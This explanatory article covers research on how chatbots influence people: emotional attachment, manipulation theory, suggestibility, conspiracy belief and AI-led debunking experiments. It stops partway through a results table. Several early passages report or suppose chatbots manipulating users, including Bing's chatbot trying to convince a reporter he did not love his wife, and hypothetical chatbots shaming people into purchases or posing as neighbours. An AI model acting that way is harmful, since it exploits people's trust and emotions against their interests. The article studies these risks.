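# How conversational AI influences people: emotional attachment, persuasion and belief in conspiracy theories

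## How a system that only produces text could influence people

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, reply to a person's messages in ordinary language. Current ones run on large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text. People ask them for facts, for help with letters and, increasingly, for company. Psychologists, political scientists and security researchers study whether these conversations change people's opinions, make them attached to the chatbot, or lead them to act differently.

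A sceptic may ask how much there is to study. A chatbot has no body and no official authority, and if it can only write, the user can simply end the conversation.

### Harari's argument from language

In April 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization* that text alone is enough to influence people. His argument starts with institutions such as human rights, which people created by telling stories and writing laws rather than finding them in their DNA. Similarly, money has value because of what bankers and finance ministers tell the public about it, and more than 90% of it exists only as digital records, not banknotes. A month earlier, Harari had called language "the operating system of human culture", in a passage quoted in *AI Devouring Human Culture* (Berkowitz, 2023).

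Harari then argues that software that has mastered language can form an intimate relationship with someone through conversation. Intimacy changes opinions, and he thinks it is the most efficient weapon in politics. He also argues that a person wastes their time trying to change a chatbot's declared opinions, while the chatbot can adjust its messages until they persuade the person.

The last step does not require a machine to love anybody. For "fake intimacy" it is enough that the human feels attached. Harari's example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in June 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient, and who lost his job over it. Harari thought the claim was probably false and found it far more interesting that Lemoine was willing to risk a well-paid job. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) is a transcript of a Davos talk in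 which Harari again said that AI can describe love better than any poet, but that there is "zero evidence" that it feels anything.

These steps are not equally well supported. Law and money depend on language, but writing well isn't enough to influence them. A finance minister's sentence about the currency matters because a finance minister wrote it. Harari's argument therefore depends mostly on intimacy, for which he gives only one example. Lemoine's story shows that a person can care enough about a chatbot to risk his job for it, but not how common such concern is or whether anyone could steer it.

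Within months, the same worry appeared in *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper of October 2023. It discusses feigned intimacy under "loss of control", the risk that people lose the ability to direct or stop AI systems. *Frontier AI* argues that because AI operates almost entirely in the digital realm, the most immediate dangers would come from AI manipulating people or exploiting software flaws. It cites a companion chatbot (one that a company offers as a friend, partner or confidant) built on GPT-3, an early large language model. The chatbot quickly built trust and intimacy with users, one of whom reported being "happily retired from human relationships". The paper also cites an online study in which 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a model that favoured one side. Afterwards, the participants agreed with that side considerably more often. The study is better evidence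 than the chatbot example because it measured a change of opinion, and that change occurred without any intimacy.

The UK government published the paper to inform that year's AI Safety Summit and did not adopt it as policy. According to the paper, many experts think loss of control is very unlikely. Even so, the government's AI Security Institute now lists "Human Influence" among its research areas.

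### Four routes from text to action

Text can change what a person does in at least four ways, and they depend on different things.

The simplest route is argument. A shopper asks a chatbot which washing machine to buy, reads its reasons and orders the one that seems best. The shopper needs some trust that the reasons are sound, but no feelings about the chatbot. Harari also allows for this route, imagining people who treat one AI adviser as an oracle and stop consulting other sources.

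An emotional bond can influence people in a different way. Suppose the same shopper has confided in a companion chatbot every evening for a year, and one night it mentions a washing machine in passing. In *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans*, Peter, West and Riemer (2025) ask what could be more effective than a trusted companion casually recommending a product. Writing in *Nature* in March 2023, the philosopher Carissa Véliz raised a harsher possibility, that a chatbot could shame someone into an expensive purchase. She started from a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love to the reporter Kevin Roose and tried to convince him that he did not love his wife. Roose was looking for a story, but other people turn to chatbots for comfort. In a UK survey of 750 people from the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025), nearly 1 in 20 said they relied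 on ChatGPT for emotional support, and about 1 in 5 had at least once preferred a chatbot's relationship advice to that of a therapist or trusted friend. The first figure is rough because it represents fewer than forty people.

A chatbot can also pose as a human. For example, a resident arguing about parking charges on a neighbourhood forum might take a chatbot's complaints as seriously as a neighbour's because its account claims to live two streets away. According to Peter and colleagues, current chatbots reliably pass the Turing test, in which a person judges from the conversation alone whether the other party is human.

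Finally, a system with access to a payment account can pay people to do things. For example, a student might see an advertisement offering ten pounds for a photograph of a shop's opening hours, take the photograph and collect the money. The student does the task for the money without being persuaded of anything, and it hardly matters whether a person or a program placed the advertisement. AI systems that hire people rely on this method.

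Distinguishing the routes of influence matters because a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Harari's first proposal for regulation is to require AI systems to disclose that they are AI. This would address an AI that poses as a neighbour, but not an AI companion whose user already knows what it is. Peter and colleagues accordingly call disclosure necessary but insufficient. Véliz wants chatbots to stop using emojis and emotive language, which would address the emotional bond but not influence through argument or payment.

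### ELIZA and the habit of seeing a mind

The bond depends on anthropomorphism, which means attributing human feelings, intentions or understanding to something that is not human. People anthropomorphized chatbots long before large language models existed. Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) described a program he wrote at MIT that conversed by rearranging what the user typed.

ELIZA scans a sentence for keywords and picks the one with the highest rank. Each keyword has templates that split the sentence into parts, and each template has rules for reassembling those parts into a reply. A sentence of the form "I am BLAH" becomes "How long have you been BLAH". For "It seems that you hate me", the template matches "you" with "me" somewhere after it, keeps the words in between, and produces "What makes you think I hate you". The program uses all its replies for a template before repeating one. If it finds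 no keyword, it prints something like "Please go on" or returns to a remark the user made earlier.

Weizenbaum made ELIZA talk like a psychotherapist because a therapist can appear to know nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. ELIZA's users likewise read purpose, knowledge and insight into its replies. Some were very hard to convince that they were not talking to a human. Weizenbaum concluded that the illusion of understanding is easy to create, and added that "a certain danger lurks there".

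Some people confided in ELIZA even though they knew it was a program. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, the sense of intimacy persisted even after he explained how the program worked. Researchers now call the tendency to read understanding into a computer's output the ELIZA effect.

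These accounts are anecdotal. Weizenbaum did not report how many people tried the program or how many of them stayed unmoved. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, compared archival and printed versions of his most famous sample conversation and found that someone had tidied it before publication. They also wondered whether the women in his stories were composites, though they later became confident that they had identified the secretary. Despite these doubts, the accounts support the modest conclusion that knowing a program is a program does not reliably prevent a person from treating it as a confidant.

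ELIZA also relied almost entirely on the user's imagination to seem human. A large language model relies on it much less, since it can take on a persona and infer a user's beliefs from a message. Peter and colleagues think this makes the old advice against anthropomorphising machines futile, because the text itself is now humanlike. They do not think there is empathy behind the text.

### Persuasion and manipulation

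Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they could examine. A chatbot could persuade a borrower fairly by setting out the true cost of a loan, or manipulate them by inventing a deadline to hurry them.

Appeals to guilt are harder to classify. A charity's chatbot might tell a man that the price of the lunch he has just described would pay for a child's medicine, then ask how he will feel tonight if he keeps the money. The claim is true, but the message works largely by making him feel bad.

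Whether this is manipulation depends on which theory one holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, sorts the main theories into three families. Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses reason, usually by staying hidden. On their account the charity's appeal is probably acceptable, because it is made openly. Others see manipulation as trickery, which can produce a faulty emotion as well as a false belief. On their account the appeal is manipulative if it makes the man feel excessive guilt, but if he really ought to give, it has only pointed that out. A third group counts pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation, and guilt is pressure because it makes saying no harder.

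None of these accounts covers everything that people ordinarily call manipulation. Nagging, for instance, is neither hidden nor deceptive, and a lie need not involve pressure. Some philosophers have given up on a strict definition and treat manipulation as a matter of degree. Omissions are also hard to classify, and every chatbot answer leaves out something true. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) considers a speaker who sincerely believes a conclusion and withholds a true fact for fear that it would mislead the listener.

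Manipulation is also hard to define for software, because many definitions require an intention to manipulate and it is unclear whether a program has intentions. Michael Klenk's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, may fit better. He proposes that to manipulate is to influence someone without regard to whether the method reveals any reasons to them. In experiments, the researchers' choice of definition affects a count of "manipulative" messages much more than it affects a measured change in what people believe or do.

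### How to read the results

Many experiments on persuasion share one design. Participants rate a statement from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), talk to a chatbot, and rate the statement again. A randomly assigned control group does something else between the ratings, such as chatting about an unrelated subject. Researchers include this group because ratings change even without persuasion. People who give an extreme answer at first tend to give a milder one later, and some guess what the researchers hope to see and answer accordingly.

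Suppose the average rating falls from 70 to 58 among people who discussed the statement, and from 70 to 67 in the control group. The first group's rating fell 12 points, but it would have fallen 3 points without the conversation, so the effect of the conversation is 9 points.

Another team may have used a scale from 1 to 7, on which 9 points means nothing. To compare the two, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers usually spread around the average:

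effect in SD = (change in the chatbot group − change in the control group) ÷ SD of the answers

If answers have a standard deviation (SD) of 25 points, the 9-point effect is 9 ÷ 25 = 0.36 SD. Multiplying by the SD converts the effect back to points, so on a 7-point scale with an SD of 1.5, 0.36 SD is about half a point. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 SD moves the average person past about 64% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

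Expressing a change in SDs can mislead. If a study recruits only firm believers, their answers lie close together, perhaps with an SD of 15, and the same 9-point change becomes 0.6 SD although nobody has moved any further. An average also doesn't show how the change is spread across participants, so a 9-point drop may mean that everyone shifted a little, or that 18% of participants dropped by 50 points while the rest stayed where they were. Participants also report their own ratings, often minutes after the conversation, and many studies never measure whether the change lasts or whether people act on it.

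### The case for doubting any large effect

Others disagree with Harari and argue that people are hard to persuade and that mass persuasion usually fails. Their usual example is advertising. In 1997, Michael Phillips gathered a large body of evidence to argue that, although some advertising manipulates, its critics vastly overestimate its power over consumers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which reports his work, is just as dismissive of the power of subliminal messages and hypnosis. Some psychologists who study gullibility similarly think that people in general are hard to persuade.

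The evidence from advertising may not apply to chatbots. A poster makes the same appeal to everyone, whereas a chatbot can respond to each person's reasons for disagreeing. Fraud can also succeed when the average effect is negligible, since a swindler who fails with 99 people in 100 may still make a living. Véliz cites a 2021 study in which people consistently underestimated how susceptible they were to misinformation, so readers' confidence in their own resistance is a poor guide.

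Still, experiments can test the sceptical view. If it is right, people who talk to a chatbot should end up with ratings close to the control group's. Any difference should disappear within weeks, or shrink when the conversation takes place outside a study that pays people to keep reading.

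## What psychology has found about suggestibility and conspiracy belief

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists studied how readily words influence people. Some of this research concerns suggestibility, the readiness to accept and act on what others say or imply. Psychologists have also studied why some people believe conspiracy theories, which explain an event as the secret and usually malevolent work of a group and contradict the publicly accepted account. Believing a conspiracy theory is different from believing whatever one hears, since someone who is sure that the moon landing was staged has rejected what nearly every newspaper and teacher told them.

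### Four kinds of suggestibility

To measure hypnotic suggestibility, a hypnotist usually begins with an induction, asking the person to relax and concentrate, then makes a series of suggestions, for example that one arm has become too heavy to lift. The score is the number of suggestions the person responds to, and it varies widely between people. People who respond strongly after an induction mostly respond strongly without one too, so the tests seem to measure a general responsiveness to suggestion more than anything specific to hypnosis.

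Interrogative suggestibility is the extent to which questioning changes a person's account of events. Courts care about it because a suspect who goes along with a detective's version may confess to something they did not do.

The wording of a question can distort a memory even when nobody applies pressure. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 150 students a short film of a car accident. They asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and another 50 how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. They didn't ask the remaining 50 about speed. A week later the researchers asked all the students whether they had seen broken glass, although the film showed none. Sixteen of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of those not asked about speed. Using "smashed into" instead of "hit" more than doubled the false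 reports, though about two thirds of the "smashed" group still answered correctly.

Conformity is going along with a group. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a student sat among several others and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 participants followed the group in 37% of their answers in those rounds, although people judging alone made almost no mistakes. About a quarter of the participants never gave in. Some of those who gave in said afterwards that they had known the right answer but had not wanted to stand out. Errors also fell sharply when Asch let participants write their answers privately. The experiments therefore show what people will say in public at least as much as what they believe.

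### The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale

Gisli Gudjonsson, a psychologist and former detective, created the best-known test of interrogative suggestibility in 1983. He wanted to measure how people respond to leading questions and to pressure to change their answers, both of which occur in police interviews.

The examiner reads a short story aloud and asks the participant to repeat everything they remember. In the version that *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly* describes, the story has 180 words and 40 details, and each detail recalled earns a point for memory. After 50 minutes the participant recalls the story again and then answers 20 questions about it, 15 of which are misleading. Some assume something the story never mentioned, and others offer two false alternatives. *Evaluating autobiographical skills and their relationship with suggestibility in children* gives the example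 of an examiner asking, about a story involving a couple and a boy on a bicycle, whether John grabbed the boy's arm or his shoulder.

However well the participant has done, the examiner then tells them that they made mistakes and should try to be more accurate, and asks the same 20 questions again.

Yield 1 is the number of misleading suggestions the participant accepts in the first round, and Yield 2 is the number accepted in the second. Shift is the number of answers that change between rounds. Total suggestibility is Yield 1 plus Shift, so a participant who accepts 4 suggestions in the first round and then changes 5 answers under criticism scores 9. In one sample of 195 people, the average participant accepted 4.9 of the 15 suggestions before the criticism and 6.9 after it, and changed 3.6 answers.

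*Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls* summarises the model Gudjonsson and Noel Clark used to explain these responses. According to the model, people become open to suggestion when they are uncertain of the answer, trust the interviewer, and think they are expected to know. Even then, they can resist by saying "I don't know".

The scale has several weaknesses. Scores depend heavily on memory, since a person who has forgotten the story has little to check a leading question against. People with intellectual disabilities score high partly for this reason, and they are much less suggestible about events that mattered to them. Scores also don't show whether a person came to believe a suggestion or merely agreed with the examiner to get the interview over. A Massachusetts appeals court found no evidence in 2001 that the scale was valid or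 reliable, but an Oregon court accepted expert testimony based on it two years later.

Critics also object to the total score, because the correlation between Yield 1 and Shift is weak and in some samples negative. Hein, Scheuble and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale*, gave the test to 560 students and likewise found two separate factors. Szpitalak and Polczyk (2020), in *Reducing interrogative suggestibility*, found further support in an experiment that praised some participants for their memory and others for their independent judgement. Both kinds of praise reduced the number of answers people changed under criticism, but only praise for memory made them better at resisting the leading questions, apparently because confidence in one's independence does not help much with remembering the story.

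### Why psychologists have not found one general trait

Tests of suggestibility correlate poorly with one another, so it does not seem to be a single trait. Even the two halves of Gudjonsson's scale do not correlate reliably. One study compared 65 young offenders with adult offenders of similar intelligence and memory. The young offenders changed many more answers after criticism but accepted no more of the leading questions.

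A likely reason is that "suggestible" behaviour has several unrelated causes. A hypnotised woman whose arm will not move may experience the effect as involuntary, or may be using her imagination to produce it. A student in Asch's experiment may give the wrong answer without believing it. A witness who falsely remembers broken glass believes the memory and has felt no pressure. All three follow a suggestion, but there is no reason to expect one personality trait to govern imagination, memory and the fear of standing out.

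Since 2004 psychologists have also had questionnaires that ask people how suggestible they are in general and produce a single score. But the answers reflect only what people think of themselves, and someone who has absorbed a suggestion without noticing will not report it. So no existing test can identify in advance the people whom any persuasive speaker could sway.

### Are people gullible?

The psychologist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most of us think. He reasons that if our ancestors had believed everything they heard, others would have exploited them, and evolution would have favored those who listened less until nobody listened at all. Communication survived, so listeners must have had some protection, which Mercier calls open vigilance. People compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and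 keep track of who is competent and who wishes them well.

He also argues that people tend to be too stubborn. When participants in experiments estimate a quantity and then see someone else's estimate, they typically move only about a third of the way towards it, although moving halfway would usually make them more accurate. Large attempts at persuasion often fail too. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American election campaigns. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on whom people vote for in a general election was zero.

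Mercier argues that many of the absurd things people believe have little effect on their behaviour. In 2016 a rumour spread that Democratic politicians were abusing children in a Washington pizzeria. One man went there with a rifle to free the children. Other believers left the restaurant a one-star review, but people who were certain that children were in danger nearby would not respond that way. On this view, most of them professed the theory because it suited a hostility they already felt.

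The best reply is to accept the evolutionary argument but question how widely it applies. Vigilance relies on cues such as a confident manner, apparent concern and a good record so far, all of which a patient swindler can supply. People are also poor at spotting lies directly. In Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 review of about 200 studies, people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Repetition makes a statement seem truer, sometimes even when the reader knows it is false. Even if most people who hold a belief never act on it, the belief can still do harm if it leads some of them to refuse a vaccine.

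Mercier's case is therefore strongest for messages that contradict what an audience already thinks. The election experiments measured the effects of brief contact from campaigns that voters had good reason to distrust. They did not test the influence of a trusted adviser who talks to one person for months about things that person cannot check.

### Goertzel's survey and the self-supporting belief system

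The starting point for most psychological research on conspiracy theories is a 1992 telephone survey of 348 people in southwestern New Jersey. Goertzel (1994), in *Belief in Conspiracy Theories*, reported that most respondents thought several of ten conspiracy theories were at least probably true. People who believed one were more likely to believe others. Belief was also more common among people who distrusted others, feared for their jobs, or felt that society was getting worse and officials did not care. Education, occupation and gender made little difference. Black and Hispanic respondents believed more of the theories than white respondents did.

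Goertzel proposed that conspiracy beliefs can form a "monological" belief system, in which each belief serves as evidence for the rest. A person who thinks that the government killed Kennedy finds it easier to believe that the government spread AIDS, and then treats both beliefs as proof of how governments behave. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Psychological Research on Conspiracy Beliefs*, someone with such a system ignores awkward new information or fits it into what they already believe.

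The correlation is well established, but the explanation is open to dispute. The philosopher Hagen (2018), in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems*, argues that it is wrong or misleading to claim that believers rely on other conspiracy beliefs instead of direct evidence. Past conspiracies can also be good evidence. From 1932 to 1972, US government researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, left Black men's syphilis untreated and hid this from them. A Black respondent who suspected the health authorities in 1992 may simply have remembered Tuskegee. Franks, Bangerter and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond “Monologicality”?*, found that the believers they interviewed did not much resemble the closed and cynical believer described by the theory. They differed a good deal from one another, and many had found a community and were hopeful about political change.

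Conspiracy beliefs also cluster by subject. People who believe one theory about their political opponents tend to believe others about them, and the same is true of theories about science and medicine. It is not obvious why these clusters would form if all conspiracy beliefs belonged to a single system in which each belief supports the others.

### Three groups of motives

If evidence alone does not explain conspiracy beliefs, perhaps people benefit from holding them. In 2017 Karen Douglas and colleagues sorted the possible benefits into three groups, which psychologists now use widely.

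Some motives for believing conspiracy theories come from a wish to understand events. An unexplained disaster is hard to bear, and a plot explains it completely and identifies someone responsible. Other motives concern safety, since people who feel threatened or powerless may prefer a known enemy to random danger. The remaining motives are social. Through a theory, believers can feel that they know something others don't, find company if they are lonely, or see their group as the innocent victim of another.

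*Reasons to Believe* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2024) combined 279 studies with 137,406 participants to measure how strongly these motives correlate with conspiracy belief. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1. At 0, knowing one quantity doesn't help you predict the other, and the square of r is the share of variation the two have in common. The correlations were .14 for motives to understand, .16 for safety motives and .16 for social motives, so each kind of motive shares less than 3% of its variation with belief. The three correlations did not differ reliably from one another.

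Experiments are a better test of whether a frustrated need causes belief, because researchers create the need, for instance by making some participants feel threatened. The effects were detectable but smaller than the correlations, and they varied a great deal between studies. On this evidence, the motives are a small part of the explanation.

### Measuring the tendency to believe

Early questionnaires relied on questions about famous cases, but a question about the London bombings of July 2005 means little to someone in Brazil, and theories lose popularity over time. Wording matters too, since asking whether governments hide evidence of aliens is a milder question than asking whether alien bodies lie in a particular base in Nevada.

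Brotherton, French and Pickering (2013), in *Measuring Belief in Conspiracy Theories*, wrote 75 statements that don't mention specific events, such as that a small secret group controls the world economy. They asked 489 people to rate the statements, looked for groups of statements that each person tended to rate similarly, and kept 15 for the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs scale. These cover five themes: crimes by governments, secret global control, hidden contact with aliens, threats to personal health and liberty, and the suppression of information. Participants rate each statement from 1 (definitely not true) to 5 (definitely true), and researchers usually average or add up the ratings.

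In *Psychometric assessment of the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale*, Drinkwater, Dagnall and colleagues (2020) call the scale the most widely used measure of its kind and warn against relying on the total score alone. Two people can have the same total even if one believes in hidden aliens and the other in corrupt drug companies. A high score also doesn't always indicate error. One of the original 75 statements was that the government keeps many important secrets from the public, which is true of any country with an intelligence service.

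### Who believes

*The conspiratorial mind* (2023), which covers the widest set of predictors, pooled 170 studies with 158,473 participants. The table lists some of its results. The last column converts each correlation into the percentage of people above the midpoint on a trait who are also above the midpoint in conspiracy belief, assuming both follow bell curves. A value of 50% would mean no connection.

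| Trait | Studies | Correlation (r) | Above the midpoint in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing other groups as a threat | 5 | .56 | 69% |
| Proneness to delusions | 5 | .42 | 64% |
| Anthropomorphism | 4 | .40 | 63% |
| Paranoia | 17 | .34 | 61% |
| Belief that one's own group is great but unappreciated | 6 | .34 | 61% |
| Trust | 40 | −.26 | 42% |
| Willingness to consider opposing evidence | 6 | −.25 | 42% |
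| Resisting a tempting wrong answer to a puzzle | 23 | −.17 | 45% |
| Intelligence | 22 | −.16 | 45% |
| Agreeableness | 28 | −.07 | 48% |

Intelligence matters less to conspiracy belief than popular accounts suggest, and people of above-average intelligence are only slightly less likely than others to be strong believers. The standard personality traits, such as extraversion and openness, hardly matter. Suspicion of other people is much more closely linked to belief, though the largest correlations rest on few studies, and the one for seeing other groups as threatening could plausibly lie anywhere between .30 and .82.

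Anthropomorphism has one of the highest correlations with conspiracy belief. This makes some sense, because a person who sees intention behind the weather may also see it behind a plane crash. But the correlation comes from only four studies, with 1,255 people in total.

Many of these traits also overlap. Distrustful people tend to be anxious, for example, so either trait may correlate with conspiracy belief partly because of the other. *The usual suspects* tested many predictors together and found that only spirituality, narcissism and a lack of analytical thinking consistently predicted conspiracy belief. *Why conspiracy theorists are not always paranoid* found that conspiracy belief and paranoia form separate factors, so conspiracy belief is not just mild paranoia. Paranoid people, who think that others are out to get them personally, tended to have low self-esteem, whereas conspiracy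 belief was associated with narcissism and weaker analytical thinking.

### Do believers accept theories that contradict each other?

*Dead and Alive* (Wood, Douglas and Sutton, 2012) helped give conspiracy believers a reputation for irrationality. The researchers asked 137 British students about the death of Princess Diana. The more strongly students believed that she had faked her death, the more strongly they believed that business enemies of her companion's family had killed her (r = .25). In a second study, 102 students rated the claims that Osama bin Laden was still alive and that he had already been dead when American forces raided his house, and these ratings were also positively correlated. The second correlation disappeared when the researchers controlled for a general belief that the authorities were hiding something. They concluded that distrust of the official account makes people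 more likely to believe any alternative, even ones that contradict each other.

The evidence was weaker than the headline implied, because hardly any student believed that Diana had faked her death. The average rating for that claim was 1.52 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Such a correlation can arise even if nobody contradicts themselves by believing both theories. Suppose that 80 people out of 100 accept the official account and rate both alternatives 1 out of 5. Ten others are sure of murder (5) and doubt the faked death (2), and the last ten answer the other way round. Among these 20 doubters, the correlation between the two beliefs is −1. Across all 100 people it is .38, because the 80 who reject both theories pull it upwards.

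van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, showed that this happens with real answers. They asked 7,641 adults in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States about contradictory theories and also whether they accepted the official story. Overall the correlation was .40, close to that of the invented example. Among people who rejected the official story it was −.13, and for pairs in which someone would have to be both dead and alive it was −.25. Climate change was a partial exception. Dutch participants who rejected the official account were more likely to say that the climate is not changing if they also said that it is changing naturally.

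*Still Very Much Dead and Alive* continued the debate by reanalysing eight studies with 8,590 participants to test whether individuals broke the rules of probability. The probabilities of two mutually exclusive events cannot add up to more than 100%, so someone who thinks murder is 70% likely and a faked death 50% likely has incoherent beliefs, whatever anyone else answers. About 40% of the participants most inclined to conspiracy theories endorsed at least one incompatible theory, and the probability of incoherence was 91% for the very strongest believers.

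Both sets of results can be right. Van Prooijen and colleagues never denied that some people hold contradictory beliefs, and a person who endorses many theories has more chances to endorse two that clash. But the original correlation was poor evidence that people hold such beliefs. They point out that the same problem may affect the correlation between beliefs in theories that do not conflict, which is the basis for the idea of a conspiracist mindset. Some of that correlation must come from people who believe none of the theories.

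### Is conspiracy belief becoming more common?

Many people assume that belief in conspiracy theories is growing. As early as 2010, Swami and Coles noted in *The truth is out there* a steady increase in the share of Americans who doubted that Lee Harvey Oswald had acted alone in killing President Kennedy. In Gallup's polls, the share who suspected a conspiracy rose from 52% in 1963 to 81% in 1976 and was again 81% in 2001, but had fallen to 65% by 2023. The case is also unusual because a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 1979 that there had probably been a conspiracy.

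In 2022, Joseph Uscinski and colleagues examined repeated American polls on 46 conspiracy theories, some going back half a century, along with polls from six European countries. They also tracked general conspiracy thinking in the United States from 2012 to 2021. Belief in some theories had risen and belief in others had fallen, but they found no systematic increase by any of their measures. Polls like these could miss a small group whose members have become more extreme, but they are evidence against the idea that the internet has made the public as a whole more conspiratorial.

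### What psychologists believed about correction before 2024

Until recently, most researchers thought it was very hard to argue committed believers out of a conspiracy theory. Wood and colleagues called such beliefs "notoriously resistant to falsification", because a believer can always expand the supposed plot. For example, if investigators find no evidence of a crime, the believer can conclude that they are part of the cover-up.

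The usual explanation was motivated reasoning, which means judging the evidence so as to reach the conclusion one wants. In the classic demonstration, from 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. Half of the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing and found flaws in the other, and both sides said afterwards that they had become surer of their original view.

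This suggests that factual rebuttals of conspiracy theories don't address the reasons people believe them. If a woman believes in a plot because it makes a frightening world seem orderly, she will still be afraid after a rebuttal convinces her that the plot isn't real. Biddlestone and colleagues therefore suggest that such theories may appeal less to people who have other ways to feel informed, secure and valued.

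In 2023 Cian O'Mahony and colleagues reviewed 25 studies with 7,179 participants and found that most methods did little to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Teaching people to think critically worked best, including in a three-month university course. Timing also appeared to matter. In 2017 Daniel Jolley and Karen Douglas found that arguments against anti-vaccine conspiracy theories made people more willing to vaccinate a child if they read the arguments before the conspiracy theories, but not if they read them afterwards.

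Even then, there were reasons to doubt the most pessimistic version of this view. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and almost never saw them backfire and strengthen the belief, as some psychologists had feared. The support for motivated reasoning was also indirect. A believer who ignores a leaflet may be protecting a cherished belief, or the leaflet may not mention the evidence that convinced them. Most trials could not separate these possibilities because they gave every participant the same short text or exercise. From 2024, experiments with chatbots that answered each believer's own reasons began to challenge the earlier view.

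## Chatbot conversations that weaken conspiracy beliefs

Committed believers have often collected more evidence for a conspiracy theory than a sceptic can answer on the spot, and that evidence differs between believers. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) expected a large language model to handle this better than earlier corrections had, because it can draw on information about almost any theory and respond to each person's reasons.

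### The procedure

The experiment takes place inside an online survey. Participants read that some people attribute major events to secret plans, and they describe any such theory they find convincing. They then explain what convinced them, such as a news report or something they saw themselves. A language model condenses their answers into one sentence, and participants rate their confidence that the sentence is true from 0 to 100, with 50 meaning uncertain. The researchers exclude anyone who describes no conspiracy theory or gives a rating below 50.

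The survey software then randomly assigns participants to discuss either their theory or an unrelated subject, such as whether cats make better companions than dogs. All participants know they are writing to an AI system. If the subject is their theory, the chatbot receives their reasons and rating, along with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory is wrong. The conversation has three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average in the 2024 study. Afterwards, participants rate the same sentence again.

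In this invented example, a man thinks the government staged the moon landings. The chatbot's two factual claims come from *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). The man writes that the flag seems to wave although there is no wind on the moon, and he rates his theory at 80. The chatbot replies that a horizontal rod held out the flag's top edge. He answers that the government could have faked the landings anyway. The chatbot points out that thousands of people would have had to keep the secret for more than 50 years. After a third exchange, he lowers his rating to 66.

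That would make him a typical participant. In one of the experiments in *Just the Facts*, people who discussed their theory lowered their rating of it from 80.5 to 65.9 on average. He has become much less sure, but he still thinks the landings were probably staged.

### The 2024 experiments

The first experiment in the 2024 study began with 1,055 Americans, 72% of whom described a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief ratings fell by 16.8 points more among believers who discussed their theory with the chatbot than among those in the control group. In a second experiment, which began with 2,286 people, the difference was 12.3 points. The researchers summarised both results as a reduction of about 20% in how strongly people believed their theory, so a rating of 80 typically fell to about 64. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale,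 compared with 2% of the control group.

The first experiment's effect was 1.15 SD, which is very large for an eight-minute conversation. It was this large partly because all participants started in the upper half of the scale, so their initial ratings had an SD of only about 15 points.

Participants in the first experiment rated their belief again ten days and two months later, and their ratings had not changed significantly since just after the conversation. Even if everyone who missed the follow-up had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. Ratings of 15 well-known conspiracy theories also fell by about 3 points, although each participant had discussed only one theory.

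The chatbot ran on GPT-4 Turbo. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

In June 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the study, warned readers about errors in it. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had not screened participants exactly as their article described, and that a coding mistake had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September the researchers published a corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. It has complete data for 2,044 believers, not the 2,190 reported in the article, and still shows a reduction in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The more detailed figures above come from the original version.

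The same few researchers ran most of these experiments, so replication by other researchers matters more than usual. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

### Changing one feature at a time

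The 2024 study did not establish why the conversations worked. The evidence might have persuaded participants, but they might also have trusted a machine to be impartial, or enjoyed a patient conversation without being mocked. *Just the Facts* tested these explanations by changing one feature of the procedure at a time.

Its first study assigned 1,290 believers to one of eight versions of the conversation, all using GPT-4. The baseline version closely followed the 2024 procedure. The second study used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and assigned 903 believers to the baseline conversation, a single message from the chatbot, or a chat about something unrelated.

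| Version | What the researchers changed | People | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First study** | | | |
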